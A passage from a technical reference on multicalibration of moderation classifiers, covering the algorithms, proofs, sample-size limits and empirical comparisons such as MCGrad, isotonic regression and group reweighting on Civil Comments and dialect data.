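The collection can't include every possible set of messages. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always pick out the messages that scored 0.2 and turned out to be harmful, and object that the classifier underrated them, but nobody could have identified that set in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a reasonably simple computation can recognise from the available data, such as those defined by a combination of four features or a small decision tree.

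Calibration within a single group is a weak requirement. A classifier can meet it for a language by giving every message in that language the language's base rate of harm. The same classifier is not multicalibrated if the collection of groups includes one such as "direct threats in this language", because the rate of harm in that group is much higher.

Calibration in two groups does not guarantee calibration where they overlap. For example, 400 messages might all score 0.5, with 100 that are romanised and mention religion, 100 that are only romanised, 100 that only mention religion, and 100 with neither feature. Suppose 70% of the messages with both features are harmful, as are 70% of those with neither, but only 30% of each kind with just one. Half of all the romanised messages are then harmful, and so are half of all those that mention religion, so both groups are calibrated. But the scores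 are 0.2 too low for romanised messages that mention religion, and the algorithm will correct this only if the collection includes that combination as a group.

### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm needs labelled messages, a list of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$, the largest error it will leave alone.

1. Start with the existing classifier's scores, or with 0.5 for every message.
2. Divide the scores into narrow ranges. For each group and range, compare the average score with the observed share of harmful messages. Skip ranges that contain very few of the group's messages.
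3. If the two differ by more than $\alpha$, add the difference to each of those scores, keeping every score between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass finds nothing to correct.
5. Replace the scores within each range with their average.

The software stores the corrections and applies them in the same order to each new message.

In this invented example, a classifier scores 500 messages at 0.60: 300 in Arabic script (40% harmful), 100 in romanised Arabic (60% harmful) and 100 in romanised Hindi (30% harmful). The collection of groups contains "Arabic" and "romanised", and the tolerance is 0.02.

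| Group and score | Messages | Share harmful | New score | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic at 0.60 | 400 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.0180 |
| Romanised at 0.60 | 100 (all Hindi) | 30% | 0.30 | 0.0180 |
| Romanised at 0.45 | 100 (all Arabic) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.0045 |
| Arabic at 0.45 | 300 (all in Arabic script) | 40% | 0.40 | 0.0015 |

The score for the romanised Arabic messages was right at the start, but the first correction made it wrong and the third made it right again. Because corrections can interfere in this way, overlapping groups can't be corrected independently, as *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out.

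### Why the corrections come to an end

Every correction lowers the mean squared error, the average of $(Y-S)^2$ over all messages, so the algorithm can't cycle through the same scores even though one correction can undo another.

Take the messages in one group and score range, and let $d$ be the average of $Y - S$ among them. The algorithm adds $d$ to each score. Averaging over these messages,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-S-d)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-S)^2] - 2d\,\mathbb{E}[Y-S] + d^2 = \mathbb{E}[(Y-S)^2] - d^2.$$

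If the set holds a share $m$ of the data, the overall mean squared error therefore falls by $m d^2$. Moving any score outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer of 0 and 1 reduces the error further, because $Y$ is always 0 or 1.

For example, suppose 10% of messages are in one dialect, and all of them score 0.7 although only 52% are harmful. The correction changes their scores to 0.52 and lowers the mean squared error across all messages by 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324.

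Each correction lowers the mean squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If each correction covers at least 0.1% of messages and fixes an error of more than 0.05, it lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.001 × 0.05² = 0.0000025. Scores that all start at 0.5 have a mean squared error of 0.25, so there can be at most 100,000 corrections. The real number will be smaller because nobody can predict harm perfectly, so the error never gets near zero.

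This limit does not depend on the number of groups, but the running time does, because each pass checks every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search can be faster if a learning algorithm can reliably detect even weak patterns of the kind that define the groups. They also show that multicalibration is, in general, about as hard as that learning problem, which researchers believe is intractable for many kinds of group. A practical algorithm that searches a huge collection quickly may therefore miss a miscalibrated group.

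The proof assumes that the algorithm has access to the true averages, but a company has only a sample of labels. Each correction changes which messages fall into which score range, so later checks depend on earlier results from the same labels, and the algorithm can fit noise. Drawing fresh labels for every correction would avoid this but would be very expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what each check returns to either confirmation that the score is close enough or, if it isn't, a slightly noisy estimate of the rate of harm. This technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a result, and it lets the algorithm use one sample for all the checks.

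The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from the 50 single features to all 251,175 combinations roughly triples that logarithm. But groups defined by four features are much smaller, and their small size increases the number of labels needed far more.

Each correction reduces squared error, so multicalibration doesn't require a company to give up accuracy, whereas equalising error rates often does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for any set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error within $6\alpha$ of the best in the set, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. This guarantee is a weaker argument than the reduction at each step, because it is loose when harm is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, scoring every message 0.01 gives a mean squared error of 0.0099, already far below the 0.06 that a tolerance of 0.01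 allows.

### When a small language can fail unnoticed

Several definitions of approximate multicalibration are in use, and they treat small groups very differently. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a size-weighted error:

$$\max_{g}\ \sum_{v}\ \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{S=v\}\,(v-Y)\,]\,\bigr|.$$

The average is over all messages, not only those in the group, so a language with 0.5% of traffic can add at most 0.005 to it. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could give every harmless message in that language a score of 1 and every harmful one a score of 0 and still pass.

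*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) gives an algorithm for a stricter version of multicalibration, in which the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the group's share of the data. A conditional definition is stricter still, because it averages the error over only the group's own messages. The table shows the largest error each version allows when the tolerance is 0.01 and all of a group's messages have the same score.

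| Group's share of messages | Size-weighted | Square-root | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1% | any | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5% | any | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The square-root version protects small groups less than the table suggests, because Haghtalab and colleagues apply the limit to each score range separately. If a language makes up 0.5% of traffic and its messages are spread evenly over ten ranges, its messages in each range are only 0.05% of all messages, and the limit of about 0.07% again allows any error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues anticipated this problem and measured error relative to the number of messages in each group and score range, so errors still show up when a group is spread thinly over many scores.

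Conditional definitions need exemptions because nobody can reliably measure an error from a handful of messages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require every group to hold some minimum share of the data and exempt a fraction $\alpha$ of each group. In *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020) explicitly limit their definition to groups with at least a share $\gamma$ of the data and to score ranges with at least a share $\psi$ of the group.

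To measure every such error to within $\varepsilon$, for any classifier in a finite set of candidates, an auditor needs a number of labels proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma\,\psi},$$

apart from logarithmic terms. Shabat and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this in its dependence on $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\psi$. The formula reflects the need for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the smallest set checked. For an accuracy of 0.05, that is 400 labels. If the set is a tenth of a language with 0.5% of traffic, the auditor must label about 800,000 random messages to find them. For a language with 10% of traffic, 40,000 would do. These figures leave out constants, so only the comparison is reliable.

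The formula assumes that the labelled messages are a random sample of all traffic. A company that can detect the small language could instead label about 4,000 messages in that language and get 400 in each of ten equal score ranges. Conditional calibration for a small language is therefore affordable if the company knows in advance to look for it, but getting the same assurance for every small group it hasn't thought of is very expensive.

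According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the square-root version needs $1/\alpha$ times as much data as the size-weighted one, or 100 times as much at a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.01$.

Even the size-weighted version requires more labels than ordinary calibration when the number of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the number of labels needed then grows as $1/\alpha^3$, up to logarithmic factors. A tolerance ten times as strict therefore takes about 1,000 times as many labels, compared with 100 times for ordinary calibration. With a small, fixed list of groups, the number of labels grows only as fast as it does for ordinary calibration, because a company can divide the messages into every combination of groups and use the observed rate of harm in each. The list has to be small because each added group can double the number of combinations,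 from eight with three groups to more than a million with twenty.

The method that achieves the $1/\alpha^3$ rate chooses scores partly at random, so the same message could pass one day and be blocked the next, which would be hard to defend in an appeal. No one yet knows whether a method without randomness can match that rate.

### Letting decision trees find the groups

The original algorithm checks groups from a list. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that instead takes all messages with the same score and tries to predict from their features which are harmful. If the score is right for every group, no model in the chosen class should predict better than the score itself. If one does, the algorithm uses that model's predictions as the new scores, rounds them to a fixed grid and repeats the process.

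Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to multicalibration for any class of models that can be rescaled and shifted, such as regression trees, as long as the scores are calibrated overall. The proof extends the earlier calculation from groups to models with any numerical output. When the model only indicates membership in one group, the squared error falls by the same $m d^2$ as before.

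MCGrad, the algorithm Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, applies this idea with boosted decision trees. A decision tree repeatedly splits messages by their features and gives each final set, called a leaf, its own adjustment. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that remain. The engineer supplies features such as language, script and country, but no list of groups.

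The current score is also one of the features, so a tree can create a leaf for messages that are in Arabic, use Latin letters and score above 0.6. Such a leaf combines a group with a score range, which is the kind of subset the original algorithm corrects.

One round of boosting is not enough. Let $f_0$ be the old score and $f_1$ the new one. After the first round, the trees have made

$$\mathbb{E}[\,h(X, f_0)\,(Y - f_1)\,] \approx 0$$

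for every tree $h$. The new scores are thus accurate on average within sets defined by the *old* scores. Multicalibration requires accuracy within sets defined by the new ones, and messages have moved between score ranges in the meantime, as the romanised Arabic messages did. MCGrad therefore runs another round with $f_1$ as the input, then another with $f_2$. If the scores stop changing, the old and new sets coincide and the condition for multicalibration holds.

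Each round adds the trees' adjustments to the log-odds of the score, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. Boosting takes small steps to avoid fitting noise, which leaves the total adjustment slightly too small, so MCGrad then multiplies the updated log-odds by a number close to 1.

MCGrad chooses the number of rounds by setting aside some labelled messages and stopping when another round would make predictions on them worse. It then refits on all the data with that number of rounds. If even the first round makes predictions worse, it keeps the original scores.

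As another safeguard, MCGrad limits how small a leaf can be. By default, a leaf must hold at least 160 messages, and the sum of $p(1-p)$ over those messages must be at least 20. The second rule matters most where scores are close to 0 or 1. A message that scores 0.01 adds only 0.0099 to the sum, so a leaf needs about 2,000 such messages. A language with 1,000 labelled messages, nearly all scored around 0.01, can't get its own leaf at that score, and MCGrad will correct it only as part of a larger set. These limits prevent wild corrections based on a few labels, but languages with the fewest labelled messages get the least help.

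Tax and colleagues prove that the error on the training data never rises from one round to the next. They also show that the multicalibration error shrinks towards zero if the scores settle, each round's trees come close to the best possible fit, and every group has at least one score strictly between 0 and 1. The stopping rule may end the process before the scores settle, so the second result may not apply to a deployed model.

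*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of boosting with depth-two decision trees. The method needs a list of groups. It guarantees a small multicalibration error if running it a second time would barely reduce the squared error. But the bound on the multicalibration error is the square root of that possible reduction, so a reduction of just 0.0001 still allows an error of 0.01. The error is also weighted by group size, so this bound doesn't protect a language with 0.5% of traffic.

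### One set of scores for different costs

Multicalibrated scores can serve customers who weigh errors differently and therefore set different thresholds, such as 0.1 for a children's game and 0.5 for a forum for adults. If, in every group, a share $p$ of the messages scored $p$ is harmful, each customer's threshold leads to the action with the lower expected loss for every group at every score. Neither customer could reduce its expected loss by making an exception for, say, romanised Arabic messages that score between 0.3 and 0.4.

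If the scores within a group are wrong by at most $\alpha$, the average loss from a decision exceeds that of the best decision by at most $\alpha(c_F + c_M)$, where $c_F$ is the loss from a wrongful block and $c_M$ is the loss from a missed harm. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $c_F = 1$ and $c_M = 9$, this bound is 0.2, a fifth of the loss from one wrongful block.

The general form of this result is called omniprediction, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists as one of the main applications of multicalibration. It covers many loss functions, but it compares the scores only with predictors of limited complexity that are related to the groups in the collection. A classifier that handled the language better could still give every customer better results.

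### New populations

Calibration can also hold when the mix of people using a service changes. In the earlier example, 72% of the dialect A messages scored 0.7 were harmful, compared with 52% of those in dialect B. The score was right overall only because dialect B supplied a tenth of the messages. If its share rose to half, only 62% of the messages scored 0.7 would be harmful. Corrected scores of 0.72 for dialect A and 0.52 for dialect B would stay accurate whatever the mix.

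More generally, let $w(X)$ be how many times more common a kind of message is in the new population than in the old one. The average error in the new population is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y-S] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(X)\,(Y-S)\,].$$

If $w$ is a weighted sum of membership in groups from the collection, the errors weighted by $w$ average to zero because each group's errors do. The company doesn't need to know in advance how the mix will change. Michael Kim and others studied this property in 2022 under the name universal adaptability.

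The equation holds only if messages with the same features are as likely to be harmful as before. A war can turn an ordinary ethnic nickname into incitement, for example, and reweighting old messages will not reveal the change. The change in the mix of messages also has to be a change in the relative sizes of groups in the collection. A group's contribution to the size-weighted error can also grow with its share of traffic. If a language's scores are 0.5 too high, it adds 0.005 to that error at 1% of traffic and 0.05 at 10%.

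### Multicalibration from ordinary training

Correcting a classifier's predictions for a miscalibrated group reduces its squared error, so a classifier trained to minimise that error might become multicalibrated without a special algorithm. Jarosław Błasiok and others proved a version of this for neural networks. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, a network of a suitable size that minimises the expected error is multicalibrated for all groups that smaller networks can identify. Intuitively, if such a group were miscalibrated, one could attach the small network that identifies it and subtract the error, which would produce a slightly larger network that predicts better. If extra size no longer helps much, no such group can remain.

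The conditions are demanding because the network has to minimise the error over the whole population, not just the training examples, and no practical method guarantees finding that minimum. Some guard models, for example, fit their training labels almost perfectly but become overconfident on new texts. Correcting the scores of a small group also barely reduces the overall error. If a language with 0.5% of traffic has scores that are 0.2 too high, fixing them would lower the mean squared error by only 0.0002. In their own experiments, Jin and colleagues found that ordinary training often left groups miscalibrated.

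### What the guarantee leaves out

Multicalibrated scores don't necessarily rank messages well. As Globus-Harris and colleagues note, if the collection consisted of randomly chosen sets of messages, giving every message the overall rate of harm as its score would nearly satisfy the definition, because each set would have about the same rate. They prove that multicalibration ensures the best possible predictions only if, wherever the true risk varies within a set of messages, some model in the chosen class predicts it better than a constant does. Guard models that can barely tell hateful romanised Hindi from harmless romanised Hindi may not meet this condition. Multicalibration would then move most of the language's scores towards its base rate, which would make them calibrated but of little use for deciding what to block.

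Multicalibration also does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that a company that predicts genetic disorders should study both populations closely enough to predict well in each, even if that means more false positives among Ashkenazi customers.

The labels are a more serious problem for moderation. If annotators misread a dialect, multicalibration makes the classifier reproduce their mistakes more faithfully, and this would look like an improvement in an audit that uses the same labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method does not address unfair data.

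The guarantee also covers only groups that can be defined using the system's features. If the language detector labels romanised Hindi as English, the scores will be calibrated for the text it labels Hindi, but not necessarily for everything Hindi speakers write. No correction based on the text can separate two people who send identical messages, such as the adult stranger and the older sibling who both ask a child to keep a secret. Adding features can help. Tax and colleagues suggest that MCGrad could use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), though they had not tested this.

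Finally, corrections fitted to last month's messages can be wrong for this month's if the messages have changed. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after such a change. Its stopping rule doesn't prevent this, because the messages it sets aside come from the same period as the rest. In moderation, some of the change is deliberate, since people respell words to get past the classifier. The corrections also apply only to one classifier's scores. If the company replaces or retrains that classifier, a score of 0.7 may no longer mean what it did when the algorithm learned to lower it to 0.52.

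## What recalibration and retraining do to group errors

When a classifier's scores are wrong for some groups, engineers can correct each group's scores separately, adjust all scores with a single curve, retrain the classifier to give neglected groups more weight, or fix the training labels. Two experiments used the same collection of English news comments, so their results can be compared fairly directly. A single curve worked surprisingly well in one experiment, while retraining to give neglected groups more weight made calibration worse in the other.

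### One curve for every group

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. One dataset, Civil Comments, contains 448,000 comments from news sites, 11% of them labelled toxic. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to score the comments and measured its calibration in 13 overlapping groups, such as comments that mention Muslims and comments that don't. The last three adjustments in the table ignore groups.

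| Adjustment | Overall ECE | Smoothed ECE in the worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.060 | 91.5% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.013 | 0.043 | 91.5% |
| Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm | 0.004 | 0.043 | 91.5% |
| Platt scaling | 0.004 | 0.045 | 91.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.044 | 91.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.002 | 0.032 | 91.6% |

*Platt scaling* extends temperature scaling. If $z$ is the difference between the model's raw values for "toxic" and "not toxic", the new score is

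$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit held-out labels. Temperature scaling sets $b$ to zero, so it can stretch or squeeze the scores but can't shift them all up or down.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower rate of harm. It sorts held-out messages by score and starts with each message's label, 1 or 0, as its new score. Wherever a new score is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until the new scores never decrease.

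The ten messages scored earlier in this reference have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, in order of score. Isotonic regression gives the first two messages a score of 0. The first 1 comes before three 0s, so those four messages all get their average label, 0.25. The next two 1s come before a 0, so those three get 0.67, and the last message gets 1. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these ten labels, but the top score is based on a single message, so isotonic regression needs far more labels than this to be useful.

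A recalibration method that ignores groups can still help the worst-calibrated group. Suppose a classifier scores every comment either 0.05 or 0.8, and in every group, 5% of the comments scored 0.05 are toxic but only 60% of those scored 0.8 are. The ECE is then 0.008 in a group where 4% of comments score 0.8, and 0.06 in a group where 30% do. The second group's ECE is higher only because more of its comments score 0.8, so lowering that score to 0.6 corrects both groups. A similar pattern is plausible in Civil Comments, where 36% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, so many of them probably get high scores.

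Isotonic regression also had more data for each correction. When Hansen and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data for recalibration, they had about 54,000 comments, and only about 1,000 of them mentioned Black people. A multicalibration algorithm has to divide those 1,000 among ten score ranges, while isotonic regression fits one curve to all 54,000. The original multicalibration algorithm also stops once errors fall below its tolerance, which may be why it left an overall ECE of 0.013.

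The results only suggest that isotonic regression works best, because the researchers repeated the experiment on just three random splits of the data, and most worst-group figures varied by 0.004 to 0.007 between splits. The other four methods are effectively tied. The smallest group had about 1,700 test comments, so even perfectly calibrated scores could show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance.

The result also didn't carry over to the study's other large models. The table gives the smoothed ECE in the worst group.

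| Task and model | No adjustment | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Positive Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Hair colour in photos, vision transformer | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| Hair colour in photos, ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| Tumours in tissue images, vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
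| Tumours in tissue images, DenseNet | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.047 |

Isotonic regression beat the original algorithm only on toxic comments. It did much worse on the other text task, Amazon reviews, where the groups were reviews containing particular words. Only 7% of reviews with "garbage" were positive, compared with 80% of those with "incredible". A classifier that gives such words too little weight will probably err in opposite directions for the two groups, which no single curve can fix. In the earlier example of two dialects with different rates of harm at the same score, isotonic regression would leave both at 0.7.

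### Gaps measured on small groups

Mokshit Surana also trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments, for *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (May 2026), but used 200,000 comments and kept 20,000 of them for testing. The classifier's overall ECE was 0.013. It was 0.010 for background comments, which mention none of the identities studied, and 0.029 to 0.134 higher for the eight identity groups.

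Surana concludes that good overall calibration hid a fairness violation in every group. But ECE overstates calibration error in small samples, and these groups are very small. The last column below is a rough estimate of the ECE that perfectly calibrated scores would have with Surana's 15 bins. It assumes that half to three quarters of each group's comments fall in the lowest bin and the rest are spread evenly over the others.

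| Comments that mention | Test comments | Measured ECE | ECE expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 0.08–0.11 |
| gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.096 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 0.05–0.06 |
| white people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 | 0.03–0.04 |
| men | 506 | 0.043 | 0.03–0.04 |
| women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.03–0.04 |

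Chance could account for most of the measured error in most groups. The evidence of real miscalibration is clearest for comments that mention white people. The measured error is highest for comments that mention Jewish people, but there are only 83 of them.

Surana reports that all eight gaps are statistically significant because their bootstrap intervals exclude zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the bootstrap inflates ECE much as it inflates the gaps between languages. For white people, the estimate is 0.077 and the interval is 0.064 to 0.144. An estimate so close to the bottom of its interval is a sign of this inflation. Surana also describes assigning each comment to only one group, but the group sizes, including background comments, add up to more than 20,000.

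Hansen and colleagues measured their worst-group error of 0.060 on much larger groups, so chance explains less of it. They trained their classifier for ten passes over the training data, compared with two for Surana's, which may have made theirs more overconfident. Together, the experiments support a real error of several hundredths in the worst group, well below 0.134.

### Retraining for neglected groups

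Surana then retrained the classifier using two methods that divide the comments into groups by identity and label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims.

*Reweighting* makes examples from rare groups count for more. With $N$ comments in $G$ groups, each comment in a group of size $n_g$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{N}{G\,n_g},$$

up to a maximum of 50. *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant. Groups with the largest losses gain weight, so the model concentrates on whichever group it handles worst.

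After reweighting, the chance that a toxic background comment would outscore a harmless comment about white people rose from 0.78 to 0.88, but the chance that a toxic comment about white people would outscore a harmless background comment fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Ranking within each identity group stayed about the same. The new classifier had mostly lowered the scores of comments that mention identities relative to the rest, without getting better at telling which of them were toxic.

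Calibration got worse, as did the number of harmless comments with extreme scores:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| ECE, white people | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| ECE, Black people | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| ECE, gay or lesbian people | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Harmless comments on white people scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
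| Harmless comments on Muslims scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Harmless comments on gay or lesbian people scoring above 0.9 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

With reweighting, the gap between white people and the background rose from 0.077 to 0.232, an increase too large to blame on sample size. The percentages for white people imply 183 harmless comments. A system that blocks comments scoring above 0.9 would have removed 1 of them after ordinary training and 19 after reweighting. One of the 19 was "His skin is white like the Clintons", whose score rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

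This is probably because training includes few examples from a rare group and strongly rewards the model for fitting each one, so the model can memorise them and become overconfident on new ones. The average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, even though more of them scored above 0.9.

Group DRO removed the measurable gaps between groups, but only because background comments became almost as badly calibrated as the rest. Its overall ECE was 0.134, ten times that of ordinary training. Scores for harmless comments mostly rose, possibly because groups of toxic comments had larger losses and gained weight, which would push all scores up. This was a fairly weak test of the method because Surana had to slow the changes in weights to keep training under control, and background comments still ended up with 83% of the weight.

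Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, also found that rebalancing can make a model worse. They predicted income and employment from census data for up to 81 groups, many of them under 0.25% of the population. Models trained on batches balanced by group were less accurate and less multicalibrated than models trained the ordinary way. *Mixup*, which trains a model on weighted averages of random pairs of examples, helped, and worked best when combined with a multicalibration algorithm. This result may not transfer to moderation, because sentences are harder to average than table rows.

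### Thresholds and deferral

Surana tried to repair all three classifiers afterwards. A search for the best temperature returned exactly 1.0 each time, which leaves the scores unchanged. This is expected for ordinary training, because the search fitted all comments together, and 91% of them were background comments whose scores were already accurate. Hansen and colleagues got better results from temperature scaling because they tried 20 fixed temperatures as well as the best-fitting one and kept whichever did best on validation data. The worst group improved, while overall ECE rose slightly.

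A temperature of exactly 1.0 is more surprising for Group DRO, whose scores were wrong everywhere. Surana argues that the method had broken the link between confidence and correctness. But the classifier still ranked comments well, with an AUC of 0.93, so its scores kept most of their information. Platt scaling or isotonic regression could probably have moved the scores back towards the real rates, but Surana tested neither.

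Setting a separate threshold for each identity barely helped. After ordinary training, the error rate for comments about white people was 19.9 percentage points above the background rate, and a separate threshold reduced this gap only to 19.7 points. For comments about Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Surana attributes these results to a small number of harmless comments with extreme scores. A simpler explanation is that the classifier separates harmful from harmless comments poorly, which no threshold can fix. Its AUC among comments about white people was only 0.76. A threshold chosen on a few hundred validation comments will also partly fit noise.

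The last repair was *deferral*, in which the classifier decides only the cases it is most confident about and sends the rest to human reviewers. When the ordinary classifier kept the most confident 70% of comments, its error rate on them fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Its error rate on comments about white people fell from roughly 25% to 12%, a larger drop in percentage points, but one that still left many errors for this group when background errors had nearly disappeared. Reviewers would never see those errors, because the classifier was confident about them.

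This agrees with earlier work outside moderation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that deferral usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Deferral worked well for models that were equally accurate in every group beforehand. The researchers used Group DRO to get such models, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023).

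In Surana's experiment, by contrast, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the Group DRO classifier deferred more. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because deferral had worked when the classifier was equally accurate across groups, and Surana's was not. Its error rate for comments about white people was 20.5 points above the background.

### MCGrad at Meta

The largest test of multicalibration so far is Meta's use of MCGrad, the algorithm that finds miscalibrated groups by itself using boosted decision trees. Tax and colleagues, who presented MCGrad at the KDD conference in 2026, report results from two of Meta's systems for training models.

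Live tests of 27 models on the first system compared MCGrad with Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better on 24, and Meta switched to it for those. Part of the gain came from better ranking. For one model, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. MCGrad can improve ranking because it uses the features of each case and works partly as an additional classifier, whereas Platt scaling normally leaves the order of cases unchanged.

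On the second system, MCGrad reduced ECE for 86% of 120 models, and the median change was a 54% reduction. The baseline models had no added calibration step, so this result doesn't show that MCGrad beats isotonic regression or Platt scaling. For the worst tenth of models, ECE rose by at least about 8%, and in a later round with 65 models it rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from different populations.

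These production figures show that MCGrad improves overall calibration and ranking, but they aren't broken down by group, so they don't show how much it reduces the error in the worst-served language or dialect. In *Beyond average*, an article from the London School of Economics, Barlow and Titherington (2026) list content moderation among the uses of calibration. Neither they nor Tax and colleagues say how many of Meta's MCGrad models moderate content.

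The group results come from 11 public datasets, all tables of facts about people, such as census records. Tax and colleagues used MCGrad to correct a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the effects of each feature. MCGrad cut the multicalibration error by 56% on average across a large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad cut the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and the original algorithm by 36%. MCGrad was the best method on only 5 of the 11 datasets in this second comparison, but the other multicalibration algorithms were given the list of groups and MCGrad was not. Tax and colleagues did not test MCGrad on text.

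### Whether simple recalibration is enough

Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first because it is fast and has no settings to tune. They also warn that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. Tax and colleagues dispute both points, citing their results at Meta and on the public datasets.

Much of the first disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. Hansen and colleagues looked for the largest error in at most 20 groups. Tax and colleagues looked for the strongest statistical evidence of error among many more groups, and on large datasets even a small error can produce overwhelming evidence. Their logistic regressions had an average multicalibration error of 29σ before correction. In a group of a million people, 29σ is an error of at most 0.015, which is too small to change many decisions.

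The starting models differed too. Logistic regression misses combinations of features that decision trees can find, so MCGrad had a lot to correct. Most of the neural networks that Hansen and colleagues trained on tabular data were about as well calibrated in their worst group before correction as after. But a weak starting model can't explain all of MCGrad's gains, because the 27 models in Meta's live tests were themselves built from boosted trees. Some gains were large enough to suggest that those models still had a good deal to learn, and further ordinary training might have captured some of it.

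The dispute over accuracy is easier to settle, because multicalibration itself doesn't have to make predictions worse. In the study by Hansen and colleagues, accuracy fell partly because some data was held back from training to make the corrections. On mortgage applications, holding it back lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Choosing settings only for their worst-group calibration can do much more damage. On Californian income data, the network corrected this way was 61.5% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the uncorrected one, and its worst-group calibration on the test data was no better. Several unrelated starting models gave the same results, which implies that the chosen version used all its data for corrections and started from a score of 0.5 for everyone. MCGrad's stopping rule avoids this problem.

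For text moderation, the Civil Comments experiment is more relevant, and it supports starting with isotonic regression. But its comments were all in English and were grouped by which people they mentioned. If scores are too high in one language and too low in another, a single curve can't correct both, however many labels it is fitted to, and the company will need corrections that account for language.

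### Attempts to remove dialect bias

Work on African American English has focused on false flags rather than calibration. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of retraining a classifier on 86,000 labelled tweets. One method trained the classifier alongside a small model that was given only each tweet's likely dialect, so that the classifier would rely on other information. Another trained it on only the one-third of tweets that were hardest for a model to learn.

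They also tried changing the labels. GPT-3, a language model, rewrote tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. The researchers relabelled a tweet as harmless if annotators had called it toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English.

The first column of figures is for tweets in the dialect. The other two come from 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

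| Training method | False-positive rate on the dialect | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Alongside a dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

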